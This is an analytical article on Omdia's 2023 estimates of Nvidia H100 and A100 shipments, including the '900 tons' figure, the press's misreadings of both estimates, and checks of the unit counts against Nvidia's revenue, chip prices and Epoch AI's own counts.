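# Omdia's 2023 estimates of Nvidia H100 shipments and the "900 tons" figure

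## What Omdia estimated, and for which quarter

In 2023 the market research firm Omdia published two estimates of Nvidia's AI chip shipments. In September it estimated that Nvidia had shipped over 900 tons of H100s, or more than 300,000 units, in the second quarter. The H100 was Nvidia's main data-center AI chip that year. In November Omdia estimated that Nvidia had shipped nearly half a million H100s and A100s combined in the third quarter. The A100 was the H100's predecessor.

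Omdia's 900-ton estimate is for H100s shipped in the second quarter. Its estimate of half a million GPUs for the third quarter includes an unstated number of A100s, which each have about a third of the computing power of an H100. Writers often merge the two estimates into one claim, that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s, or 500,000 H100s, in the third quarter.

| Published | Period | Chips counted | Units | Weight |
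|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | H100 | Over 300,000 | Over 900 tons |
| November 2023 | Third quarter of 2023 | H100 and A100 together | Nearly 500,000 | None given |

Both are estimates of shipments, meaning chips delivered during a period, not chips installed and running at a given date.

### The firm and the chips

Omdia sells research on technology markets. It has described itself as part of the business intelligence division of Informa, a British company, and its recent publications, including Galabov's *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (2026), carry the copyright of TechTarget, Inc. Its server research covers server makers' market shares, spending by enterprises, cloud companies and telecoms operators, and changes in server chips. Only subscribers can read the full reports. Others see abstracts, blog posts and press coverage. Both estimates of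 Nvidia's shipments reached the public this way, without the model used to produce them.

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Engineers first developed GPUs for video games, but the chips also suit the arithmetic of AI. According to TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead*, the Hopper design has twice as many multiply-and-add units per core as the A100, more cores, and a higher clock speed. A new 8-bit number format doubles throughput again compared with standard 16-bit training. Nvidia sold the H100 as a module for its own type of server board, as a standard plug-in card with about one-third less performance, and in a complete eight-chip server, the DGX H100.

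Nvidia was still selling the A100, from the previous Ampere generation, in 2023. It also made two versions for China, the H800 and the A800, to stay within American export rules. The research firm TrendForce listed the A800 beside the H100 and A100 as one of the mainstream chips for AI servers, in a note carried by TechPowerUp.

In October 2023 the US government tightened those rules. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that exports of the "Hopper and Ampere 100 and 800 series" now needed licenses, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. She said sales of the affected products to China and the other affected destinations had consistently made up about 20 to 25% of data-center revenue. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia saw no "meaningful impact" from the change in the quarter that ended in October. The China versions were therefore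 still on sale throughout the period covered by both of Omdia's estimates, in large enough quantities that it matters whether Omdia counted them.

Outsiders had to estimate shipments because Nvidia's results of 21 November 2023 gave data-center revenue of $14.51 billion for the quarter but no unit count for any product (NVIDIA, 2023). That revenue also covered more than chips, since Nvidia's later quarterly filing, reproduced by CapEdge, splits it into $11.91 billion for compute (chips and servers) and $2.61 billion for networking equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dataset of AI chip sales, notes that makers do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods, although Nvidia has since been more open than others about its totals.

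### The September estimate

The public knows the first estimate through press reports, the fullest of which is by Tom's Hardware, a computer hardware news site. Omdia's figure was in circulation by 16 September 2023, when Zuhair (2023) cited that report in *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*. "This quarter" in the headline would have meant the third quarter, but the article itself gives the correct quarter, Q2 2023.

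Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s, weighing over 900 tons in total, in the second quarter of calendar 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Omdia believed that an H100 weighed over 3 kilograms on average, including the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat away from the chip. Tom's Hardware presented the unit count as the total weight divided by the weight per H100, but it also reported Omdia's explanation that the firm had estimated the number of units first and calculated the total weight from that.

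Omdia expected Nvidia to sell roughly the same number in each of the coming quarters. Tom's Hardware multiplied the quarterly figure by four and wrote that Nvidia was on pace for about 3,600 tons of H100s in the year, or roughly 1.2 million chips. Omdia did not make this extrapolation, which works only as an annual rate. Omdia's second-quarter estimate and its expectation for later quarters give about 900,000 H100s from April to December 2023. The total for the calendar year reaches 1.2 million only if Nvidia had already shipped another 300,000 between January and March, which nothing in the report supports. Tom's Hardware itself called the figure a rough estimate and expected shipments to accelerate the following year.

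The September figure is narrower than the November one because it covers only H100s. Tom's Hardware guessed that Omdia had included the H800 in the count, which is plausible, since the H800 is an H100 altered for export. The figure excludes the A100, the A800 and the smaller A30, which Nvidia was still shipping to customers who already used them. Nvidia's total data-center GPU shipments in the second quarter were therefore, in the site's words, "considerably higher than 300 thousand".

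### The November estimate

Omdia's own wording of the second estimate is public in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, a review by the Omdia analysts Vladimir Galabov, Manoj Sukumaran and Aaron Lewis. The review first appeared on the Omdia blog, and the trade publication Data Center Knowledge then republished it. Galabov directed Omdia's data-center research and had held senior positions at Intel. Sukumaran had founded a company that designed data-center hardware for customers such as Facebook, and Lewis specialized in server connectivity.

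The review gives the estimate in a single sentence. The analysts wrote that Nvidia's data-center revenue of $14.5 billion for 3Q23 was in line with Omdia's expectations and indicated that "NVIDIA shipped nearly half a million H100 and A100 GPUs in 3Q23". They predicted that the number would pass half a million in the fourth quarter. They did not give the GPUs' weight or divide the total between the two chips. They also did not mention the H800 or A800, so it is unclear whether the total includes these versions for China.

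The rest of the review covers the server market as a whole. Omdia found that server shipments fell 26% in the third quarter from a year earlier, as companies put off replacing old machines. It expected 11.4 million servers to ship in all of 2023. Nvidia's chips went into a small and very expensive part of this market. According to Galabov and colleagues, the most popular server for training large language models held eight H100s or A100s. At eight per server, half a million chips would fill only about 62,500 machines.

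Server makers told Omdia that customers had to wait 36 to 52 weeks for machines with H100s. These manufacturers struggled to get enough chips from Nvidia while the large cloud companies, which head Omdia's list of H100 buyers, were absorbing most of the supply. The waits suggest that the shipment figures reflect how many chips Nvidia could deliver, not how many customers wanted. In 2024 Tom's Hardware, reporting on a later Omdia study, put the wait at around four months, down from nearly 11 months in late 2023.

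The republished text has no date, but the estimate must come from the last ten days of November 2023, probably the first few. Galabov and colleagues wrote that they had updated their long-range server forecast "this month", and Omdia lists that forecast under 17 November. They also used the revenue figure that Nvidia announced on 21 November. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023), dated 27 November, reported the same waiting times and 2027 forecast from Omdia's market update.

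In September, Omdia expected H100 shipments to hold at about 300,000 a quarter. In November, it said it had expected nearly half a million H100s and A100s combined in the third quarter. Both statements can be true without any growth in H100 shipments if somewhat under 200,000 of the third-quarter chips were A100s. H100 shipments may well have grown, but the November figure doesn't separate the two chips, so it doesn't show by how much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* leaves the A100 out of its title, although the article mentions both chips.

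### Calendar quarters and fiscal quarters

"3Q23" is also hard to interpret because Nvidia's financial year does not follow the calendar. Its fiscal year 2024 ended on 28 January 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024), so its quarters close about a month after the calendar quarters that analysts usually match them with. Nvidia's year labels add to the confusion, since the "third quarter of fiscal 2024" fell wholly in 2023.

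The $14.5 billion that Omdia set beside "3Q23" is Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal quarter from 31 July to 29 October 2023. The third calendar quarter ran from 1 July to 30 September, so the two periods share only 62 days out of about 90. Galabov and colleagues did not explain which period their half million refers to. Since they inferred the number from the revenue, it probably covers the same months, roughly August to October, despite the calendar-quarter label.

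The one-month shift matters because Nvidia's data-center revenue in that fiscal quarter was 41% higher than in the one before. If chip shipments grew smoothly at the same rate, a three-month period starting a month later would contain about 12% more chips, so half a million chips from August to October would correspond to about 450,000 from July to September. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about A100s, but too large to ignore in a precise comparison with a count that uses calendar quarters.

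The same problem is worse for the September estimate. Tom's Hardware explicitly attributed it to the second quarter of calendar 2023 (April to June), but introduced it with Nvidia's data-center revenue for the second fiscal quarter (May to July), which was $10.32 billion according to NVIDIA (2023). Nvidia's data-center revenue for the first nine months of the fiscal year was $29.12 billion. Subtracting the second and third quarters leaves about $4.3 billion for the first, which ended in April, so revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. By the same rough reasoning as above, Nvidia would have shipped about a third more chips from May to July than from April to June.

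So it matters whether Omdia's 300,000 H100s left Nvidia by the end of June, according to press reports, or by the end of July. The reports label the quarter clearly, but they do not show whether Omdia adjusted for the calendar or, as in November, used the name of the nearest calendar quarter.

The mismatch matters less for the fourth quarter. The nearest fiscal quarter ended on 28 January 2024, with data-center revenue of $18.4 billion, up 27% from the previous quarter. Omdia had predicted only that shipments would exceed half a million. Its third-quarter estimate was already close to that number, so even a small part of that growth would have been enough.

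## How the unit and weight figures were derived

### From units to tons

Omdia calculated the 900 tons by multiplying its count of 300,000 chips by 3 kg per chip, so the tonnage is not independent evidence for the count. An error in the weight of an H100 would change the tonnage but not the number of chips. Tom's Hardware cautioned that the true total weight might be below 900 tons.

At 3 kg each, 300,000 H100s weigh 900,000 kg, which is 900 tonnes or about 1.98 million pounds. Tom's Hardware gave the weight as 1.8 million pounds, which is 900 short tons of 2,000 pounds each. But 900 short tons are only 816 tonnes, enough for 272,000 H100s, so Omdia's weight, average and unit count agree only if its tons are tonnes. Tom's Hardware used the same conversion for its annual figure of 7.2 million pounds and for a list of things that weigh as much as a quarter's H100s, such as 181,818 PlayStation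 5s.

The average weight of "over 3 kg" is harder to check because Nvidia sold the H100 in several forms. Tom's Hardware gave 1.2 kg for the plug-in card. It did not know the weight of the server module and had asked Nvidia for it. In the meantime, it used the weight of a module built to another standard, OAM, which is about the same size, draws about as much power and weighs up to 2 kg with its heatsink. Assuming that 80% of H100s were modules and 20% were cards, the site calculated an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.84 kg. At that weight, 300,000 H100s come to about 550 tonnes, less than two-thirds of Omdia's figure.

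In a keynote at the Computex trade show in 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a system board with eight Hopper GPUs and put its weight at "60 pounds, 65 pounds", according to the transcript *Vocol AI 逐字稿*. In August he told investors that it weighed 70 pounds and that H100s ship to the large cloud companies in this form, which Nvidia calls HGX (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). By these figures, which are spoken and obviously rounded, an eighth of the board weighs between 3.4 and 4.0 kg.

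A single module must weigh less than that, since the board carries other parts. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) describes how the manufacturer Wistron combines eight modules with cooling and four NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs to each other. Omdia may have counted each GPU's share of the whole board. If 80% of H100s weighed 3.4 to 4.0 kg and the rest were 1.2 kg cards, the average would be 3.0 to 3.4 kg, which fits "over 3 kg". But Tom's Hardware described Omdia's figure as the weight of a GPU with its heatsink, so this is only a possible explanation.

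At the site's lower average of 1.84 kg, 500,000 chips would weigh 920 tonnes, which makes the merged claim of 900 tons and 500,000 H100s seem consistent. At Omdia's own figure of 3 kg, they would weigh 1,500 tonnes. There is no evidence that this near match at 1.84 kg led anyone to merge the two estimates.

### What Omdia disclosed about its unit counts

Press reports of the September estimate do not explain how Omdia arrived at 300,000 H100s. Omdia covers GPUs in its subscriber product, the Server Silicon Tracker, and lists a third-quarter edition under 29 September 2023. The estimate may have come from the same research.

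For the November estimate, Galabov and colleagues inferred the number of GPUs from revenue that matched their forecast. This works only if Omdia had the right prices and mix of chips, because assuming too low a price and too many chips could have produced the same revenue forecast. Omdia has not published its prices or its mix.

Other analysts said more than Omdia about their inputs. In August 2023, Patel, Xie and Nishball, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed the supply of advanced chip packaging and memory, buyers' spending plans, property and power data for new data centers, and information from server makers. Omdia also had information from server makers, since it quoted their waiting times, but it did not say whether it used this information in its count.

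Revenue is at least a suitable basis for estimating shipments because, as Patel and colleagues explain, Nvidia books it when it ships finished boards to server manufacturers. The manufacturers must then build the servers and often help install them on another continent. Patel and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example in which Nvidia books a sale in July and a cloud company starts renting out the machines in November. Nvidia's revenue for a quarter therefore reflects the chips it delivered, including many that were not yet running.

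### Chip prices in 2023

Without access to Omdia's model, the only way to test its counts is to divide Nvidia's published revenue by reported chip prices. The calculations below are not Omdia's.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses price reports to estimate that in 2023 an H100 cost $27,000 to $35,000 and an A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000. The versions for China, the H800 and A800, cost about the same. Reuters reported a price of about $280,000 for a server with eight H800s, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for one with H100s, and the Financial Times reported about $10,000 for an A800. The calculation can therefore use the H100's price for the H800 and the A100's price for the A800.

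The low end of the H100 range is questionable. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia charged $195,000 for the eight GPUs in an HGX server, or about $24,000 each. Epoch AI found no other reports of such a price in mid-2023, when H100s were scarce, and doubted that buyers could get it outside the bundle. Huang's keynote offers some support for the estimate, since he priced the eight-GPU board at $200,000, or $25,000 per GPU with the board included. In late 2025 he said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, which is also $25,000 each, but both numbers are round and include later years, when prices were lower.

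TrendForce put the average price of the H100 and H800 at 2 to 2.5 times that of the A100 and A800, according to the electronics news site Evertiq. The midpoint of Epoch AI's A100 price range is about $12,200 (a geometric mean, which Epoch AI also uses for the H100). Applying TrendForce's ratio to that midpoint would give an H100 price of $24,400 to $30,500, somewhat below Epoch AI's H100 range.

A unit count derived from revenue can be far off if the assumed price is wrong. In *Exploding AI Power Use*, Lin, Wijayawardana and colleagues (2024) forecast the electricity demand of data centers. They divided Nvidia's expected data-center revenue of $12 billion for the quarter to October 2023 by $10,000, the price of an A100, then multiplied by four to get 4.8 million GPUs a year. The quarterly figure of 1.2 million is more than twice Omdia's estimate because they treated all the revenue, including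 that from networking equipment, as sales of the cheaper A100.

### Testing the third-quarter count

The first step is to subtract networking equipment from Nvidia's data-center revenue. Compute revenue was $11.91 billion in the quarter to October 2023, or 82% of data-center revenue, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024). Omdia seems to have counted nearly all of this as GPU sales. It later put Nvidia's data-center GPU revenue for 2023 at $34 billion, according to T0@st's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Business Predicted to Generate $87 Billion in 2024*. Nvidia's compute revenue for that calendar year, calculated from its fiscal quarters, was about $35 billion.

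The next step is to choose a mix of chips. There is no published figure, but it is reasonable to assume that four in five of the GPUs were Hopper chips (H100s and H800s) and the rest were A100s and A800s. Nvidia was moving to the newer generation. Epoch AI notes from the company's earnings commentary that H100 revenue was "much higher than A100" by January 2023 and that A100 revenue was falling by September. But Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in August that the company was "still selling both of these architectures", and TrendForce expected demand to shift only gradually towards the H100 and H800 in the second half of the year.

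At Epoch AI's lowest prices, the average GPU costs 0.8 × $27,000 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $23,600, so $11.91 billion buys about 505,000 GPUs. At the highest prices, the average is $31,000 and the total is about 384,000. Omdia's "nearly half a million" is near the top of this range.

Omdia's estimate of half a million GPUs is less of an outlier if Nvidia sold more A100s. Half a million GPUs for $11.91 billion averages about $23,800 each. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, $30,700 for an H100 and $12,200 for an A100, that average requires roughly 314,000 Hopper chips (about 63%) and 186,000 A100s. The Hopper count is close to Omdia's September forecast that H100 shipments would stay at about 300,000 a quarter. Omdia could therefore have reached half a million by assuming ordinary prices and a large share of A100s, or low prices and a small share.

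Omdia probably included the chips made for China in its total, counting H800s as H100s and A800s as A100s. If it had left them out, and China's 20 to 25% share of data-center revenue also applied to compute revenue in the third quarter, only $8.9 billion to $9.5 billion would remain for the half million GPUs, or less than $19,100 each. Even at Epoch AI's lowest prices, about half of the GPUs would then have to be A100s.

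Some compute revenue came from other products, and subtracting it would lower all of these counts. Epoch AI assumes that software and cloud services made up 1 to 5% of compute revenue. One analyst forecast 2023 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for the L40, a less powerful data-center GPU. Nvidia also sold some complete servers. Epoch AI estimates that the other components in these servers made up less than 10% of data-center revenue, but it has already widened its price ranges to allow for them.

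### Testing the second-quarter count

The September estimate is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Compute revenue was $8.61 billion in the quarter to 30 July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Segment Information*. At $27,000 each, 300,000 H100s would account for $8.1 billion of that. The remaining $0.5 billion would pay for only 34,000 to 51,000 A100s. Yet by Kress's account, large cloud companies were deploying servers with both generations "in volume" that quarter.

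Any higher price fits the revenue figures less well. At about $28,700 each, H100 sales alone would equal all of Nvidia's compute revenue for the quarter. At $35,000 each, they would total $10.5 billion, more than Nvidia's entire data-center revenue for the quarter, including networking.

The problem is worse if the second quarter means April to June. April belongs to Nvidia's previous fiscal quarter, when compute revenue was only $3.36 billion. Adding a third of that quarter's compute revenue to two-thirds of the next quarter's gives roughly $6.9 billion for April to June. For that revenue to include 300,000 H100s, Nvidia would have had to sell them for less than $22,900 each and sell no A100s.

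The table shows how much each assumption changes the results. The first row uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges and Nvidia's fiscal quarters, and assumes that four in five chips are Hopper. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | All GPUs, third quarter | Hopper chips only, second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 441,000 | 255,000 |
| H100 at $27,000 | 495,000 | 287,000 |
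| H100 at $35,000 | 391,000 | 226,000 |
| A100 at $10,000 | 448,000 | 259,000 |
| A100 at $15,000 | 432,000 | 250,000 |
| 60% Hopper chips | 511,000 | 222,000 |
| 100% Hopper chips | 388,000 | 281,000 |
| Calendar quarter | 400,000 | 203,000 |
| H100 at $25,000 | 531,000 | 307,000 |
| Omdia's estimate | Nearly 500,000 | Over 300,000 |

The A100's price has little effect on the results. For the third quarter, the share of Hopper chips has the largest effect, a difference of 123,000 GPUs between 60% and 100%, although those limits are guesses. The H100's price has the next largest, a difference of 104,000 across Epoch AI's range. For the second quarter, price and mix each make a difference of around 60,000 chips, and the choice of calendar or fiscal quarter matters almost as much. A higher share of Hopper chips lowers the third-quarter result because the same money buys fewer GPUs in total,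 but it raises the second-quarter result because that one counts only Hopper chips.

If the price stays within Epoch AI's range, no single change raises the second-quarter result to 300,000. The $25,000 price implied by Huang's keynote does, and it leaves room for Omdia's third-quarter figure, but at that price April to June still yields only about 245,000 Hopper chips. Omdia's September estimate is therefore most plausible if Nvidia was receiving around $25,000 per H100 and the "second quarter" was Nvidia's fiscal quarter, May to July.

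## How the press and later research repeated the figures

Several news sites took Omdia's estimates from Tom's Hardware, and some of their mistakes came from gaps or loose wording in its two articles.

### Weight and units

In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* followed the weight of an H100 with the words "so Nvidia shipped over 300 thousand H100s". Omdia had calculated the tonnage from the number of chips, but this wording made it easy to think that Omdia had done the reverse. Zuhair, whose article for the hardware site Wccftech drew on the Tom's Hardware article, gave only the reverse calculation, deriving the number of chips from the tonnage. He wrote that Omdia had not explained why it gave shipments by weight, and he presumed that a vendor had supplied the shipping figures.

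The reversed order makes the estimate look stronger than it is, because a tonnage from a vendor or a freight company would be physical evidence, independent of any model of Nvidia's sales. There is no sign that anyone gave Omdia a weight, though the guess about a vendor could be right for the unit count. In December 2024 the Financial Times wrote that Omdia bases its estimates on companies' capital spending, server shipments and "supply chain intelligence" (reposted as Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*).

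Zuhair also took the figure to mean that Nvidia was on track for its reported plan to ship 1.5 to 2 million AI GPUs in 2024. At 300,000 H100s a quarter, Nvidia would have shipped 1.2 million a year.

Guru3D's *Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's H100 compute GPU shipments in Q2* was more careful. It gave the correct quarter and the same caveats as Tom's Hardware about the H800 and older chips. Its one mistake was crediting Omdia with a full-year projection that Tom's Hardware had made.

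### From "H100 and A100" to "H100"

Tom's Hardware also used a different headline for the story from the one that dropped the A100 from Omdia's third-quarter total. This headline, preserved on the site's forum, is *Nvidia AI and HPC GPU sales reportedly approached half a million units*. It is accurate, but the forum post begins with the claim that Nvidia sold nearly half a million H100s.

Other sites then made the same change in their text. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* has a correct headline, but the article says that Nvidia sold 500,000 "of its H100 AI chips" in the quarter. ExtremeTech also changed "nearly" to "over", writing that Nvidia had moved "over half a million units of that one GPU", according to the extract in APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone*.

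PC Gamer checked the number against Nvidia's revenue. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, 500,000 H100s would bring in $10 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue of $14.5 billion was near the middle of that range, so the site concluded that "it all adds up". This check is very weak because the price range is so wide that any count from about 360,000 to 725,000 would pass. The revenue also includes networking equipment, and Omdia had inferred its count from the same revenue, so the two were bound to roughly agree.

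This kind of miscount can also distort price estimates. When Meta said it wanted 350,000 H100s, PC Gamer's *Meta's insatiable appetite for Nvidia AI chips* used Nvidia's AI revenue and "its unit shipments of H100" to judge what Meta was paying. If the article used the half-million figure for those shipments, its result averages the prices of H100s and much cheaper A100s, and the price of an H100 alone would be higher.

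Some reports said that the total included A100s as well as H100s, among them Jacobs's *Nvidia sold 500,000 AI GPUs, Meta and Microsoft purchased most* and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Sold “Half a Million” AI GPUs In Q3 2023*.

Moomoo's *NVIDIA sells 500,000 GPUs in a frenzy* could lead readers to confuse the September and November estimates. Its summary puts the 500,000 GPUs of the third quarter next to "nearly 1,000 tons of graphics card shipments". A few lines later the article gives the 900 tons as an earlier estimate for the second quarter, but someone who read only the summary would think both figures described the same quarter.

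### The list of buyers

Omdia's November market update also included a chart of Nvidia's largest customers for the whole of 2023. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft and Meta would each receive more than 150,000 H100s "by the year's end", three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle. Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs*, which cites The Register, and TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* gave the same period. *The GPU haves and have-nots* (2023), a short note in The Verge, presented the chart as an estimate of Nvidia's largest customers "this year". Omdia published the chart in late November, so the figures for the last few weeks of the year must have been a forecast.

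Tom's Hardware gave the same numbers directly after the third-quarter total, without saying what period they covered. Three articles that cite it then treated them as third-quarter purchases. PC Gamer wrote that Google and Amazon had each bought 50,000 H100s "in the most recent quarter". ExtremeTech named Meta and Microsoft as the biggest customers of the past quarter, with 300,000 between them, and said "the other 200,000" went to Oracle, Tencent, Google and Amazon. Jacobs divided the half million among the same six companies. Wccftech and igor'sLAB made the same mistake about the period, and igor'sLAB also gave the total for Meta and Microsoft as 150,000 chips, half of Omdia's figure.

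The misreading was easy to believe because two buyers at 150,000 and four at 50,000 make exactly 500,000, the rounded total for the quarter. But the chart had more than six buyers. Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023) named nine, and PC Gamer also mentioned Tesla.

| Buyer | Chips, all of 2023 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 300,000 |
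| Google | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 450,000 |
| Tencent (H800s) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| CoreWeave | 40,000 | 540,000 |
| Baidu | 30,000 | 570,000 |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | 595,000 |
| Tesla | 15,000 | 610,000 |

These ten companies bought 610,000 chips, more than Omdia's total for the third quarter, even though that total includes A100s and the chart, according to The Information, counted only H100s and H800s. Wallstreetcn specified that Tencent's chips were H800s. Baidu's and Alibaba's probably were too, since both are Chinese companies. If the six largest buyers had taken 500,000 of these chips in the third quarter, Omdia's total would have included no A100s and left no chips for CoreWeave, Tesla or server makers such as Dell.

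Omdia's estimates for 2024 are also consistent with the 2023 list covering the full year. The Financial Times reported Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than triple its purchases in 2023. That puts Microsoft's 2023 purchases below about 162,000, so 150,000 is plausible for the whole year. It could be a quarterly figure only if Microsoft had bought almost nothing in the other nine months. The Register reported that Hopper shipments to the 12 largest customers in Omdia's estimates also more than tripled in 2024, to over two million, in an article reposted on an investors' forum as *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*. That implies roughly 650,000 shipments to those customers in 2023.

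The annual list is also compatible with Omdia's September estimate, which implies 900,000 H100s for April to December. The ten named buyers would account for roughly two-thirds of that total.

The Information showed the chart to chip experts and AI practitioners, who said it looked "directionally accurate". The Verge's writer found that Meta and Microsoft's wide lead over everyone else matched what sources had said in recent months. These comments are decent support for the order of the buyers and the size of that lead, but they don't confirm a figure of 150,000 as opposed to, say, 120,000, and the estimates are also very round.

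### Use in research

An error in a shipment figure can carry over into other research estimates. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. To measure their coverage of the world's total, they divided the number of chips of each type in their dataset by an estimate of how many the maker had produced up to 2025. If the production estimate is too high, the dataset seems to cover less than it does.

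One paper puts Nvidia's H100 shipments at about 500,000 for all of 2023. It cites an HPCwire article from August 2023, whose title is about whether 550,000 H100s will be enough for the year, and a Tom's Hardware article from October about Nvidia's plans for 2024. Both came out before Omdia's November estimate of half a million for a single quarter, so the paper's figure has a different origin.

Pilz and colleagues' A100 figure does come from Omdia. They write that Nvidia reportedly shipped 500,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2023, citing Tom's Hardware's November article. The article's headline mentioned the H100 and its text mentioned both chips, so neither supports a count of A100s alone. PC Gamer and ExtremeTech made the reverse mistake. Pilz and colleagues used the 500,000 figure, and their view that A100 production probably peaked in 2023, to estimate that Nvidia had made 1.5 to 3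 million A100s in total.

They do not give a formula for deriving the total from the quarterly figure, so the effect of correcting that figure is partly guesswork. If 186,000 of the third-quarter chips were A100s, the number that fits Omdia's total at mid-range prices, and the estimate of all A100s shrinks in proportion, that estimate would fall to between 0.56 and 1.1 million. The dataset's 234,000 A100s would then be 21 to 42% of the total instead of 8 to 16%. This probably overstates the effect, because Nvidia had been making A100s since 2020 and the original range could be about right even though the quarterly figure behind it is wrong.

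By contrast, the figure of 500,000 H100s for 2023 is low compared with Omdia's estimates. The seven buyers outside China in the table above account for 505,000, before counting any other buyers. Replacing 500,000 with the 900,000 implied by Omdia's September estimate would lower the dataset's coverage of H100s by a few percentage points.

| Chips | Total made, millions | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
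| H100 and H200, published estimate | 2.5–4.5 | 18–33% |
| H100 and H200, with 900,000 H100s in 2023 | 2.9–4.9 | 17–29% |
| A100, published estimate | 1.5–3.0 | 8–16% |
| A100, scaled to 186,000 in the third quarter | 0.56–1.1 | 21–42% |
| All AI chips, published estimate | 9.6–13.1 | 9–13% |
| All AI chips, with both changes | 9.1–11.6 | 10–13% |

The shares in the table come from dividing the paper's rounded chip counts. For the H100 and H200, Pilz and colleagues report a slightly higher range of 20 to 37%.

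The two changes largely cancel out in the total, which also includes more than 4 million of Google's own chips and a million H20s, a later Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The paper's overall conclusion, that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, does not depend on either figure.

The upper limit for the H100 and H200 has a more serious problem, unrelated to Omdia. Pilz and colleagues reached 4.5 million by assuming Nvidia made a million H100s a quarter in 2024, based on an analyst's figure of up to 1.5 million for the fourth quarter. But Nvidia later disclosed that it had shipped only 4 million Hopper chips through October 2025, a total Epoch AI uses to check its own model.

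The H100 total also affects the paper's estimates for individual companies. Microsoft probably provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. Pilz and colleagues assumed that it kept that share in 2024 and received 19% of all H100s, or 475,000 to 855,000. Omdia's estimates for Microsoft, 150,000 in 2023 and 485,000 in 2024, total 635,000, near the middle of that range.

The paper lists 200,000 chips for Amazon, 170,000 for Google and 230,000 for Tencent, which match Omdia's 2024 estimates after rounding. The comparison is meant to show what each company owned at the end of 2024, but these three entries cover only that year's purchases. Omdia's 2023 chart could fill part of the gap. Its full-year figure of 50,000 chips for Google would bring the company's total to 220,000. Someone who mistook the 50,000 for one quarter's purchases and multiplied it by four would get a total of 370,000.

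Epoch AI now uses each large cloud company's share of Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many Nvidia chips the company bought. It notes Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI divides that revenue among Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the shares slightly where the companies' capital spending suggests a different figure, as it did for Meta.

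## Comparison with other counts, and use for estimating AI compute

Epoch AI has also estimated how many chips of each type Nvidia sold in each quarter of 2023. These estimates are the closest public figures to what Omdia counted.

### How Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported compute revenue for each fiscal quarter and divides it among the chip types, mostly using what Nvidia told investors about its sales. For most of 2023, it assigns about 20% to the H800 and A800, and shifts the rest from the A100 to the H100 over the year. It then divides each chip's revenue by the chip's price. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

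The last step converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this step assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. The table gives the medians that Epoch AI calculated in January 2026.

| Chip | Jan–Mar 2023 | Apr–Jun 2023 | Jul–Sep 2023 | Oct–Dec 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 56,536 | 150,868 | 259,631 | 422,172 |
| H800 | 7,397 | 32,275 | 56,780 | 19,971 |
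| A100 | 58,773 | 64,286 | 54,904 | 15,130 |
| A800 | 29,250 | 26,235 | 28,404 | 9,071 |
| All four | 151,956 | 273,664 | 399,719 | 466,344 |

The medians look more exact than they are, because Epoch AI leaves them unrounded to make totals slightly more accurate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists updates to the dataset since January, the latest on 24 November 2026. The 2023 counts have probably changed little, if at all. When Epoch AI later calculated computing power per dollar, its spending figures for 2023 matched these unit counts at $30,000 per H100.

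### The second and third quarters

Omdia's estimate of over 300,000 H100s for the second quarter is about twice Epoch AI's median of 150,868 (90% range 127,870 to 179,142). Omdia probably also counted the H800, which Epoch AI puts at 32,275 chips (26,007 to 39,805). Including it raises Epoch AI's total to about 183,000. Even the two upper limits add up to only about 219,000, well below Omdia's estimate.

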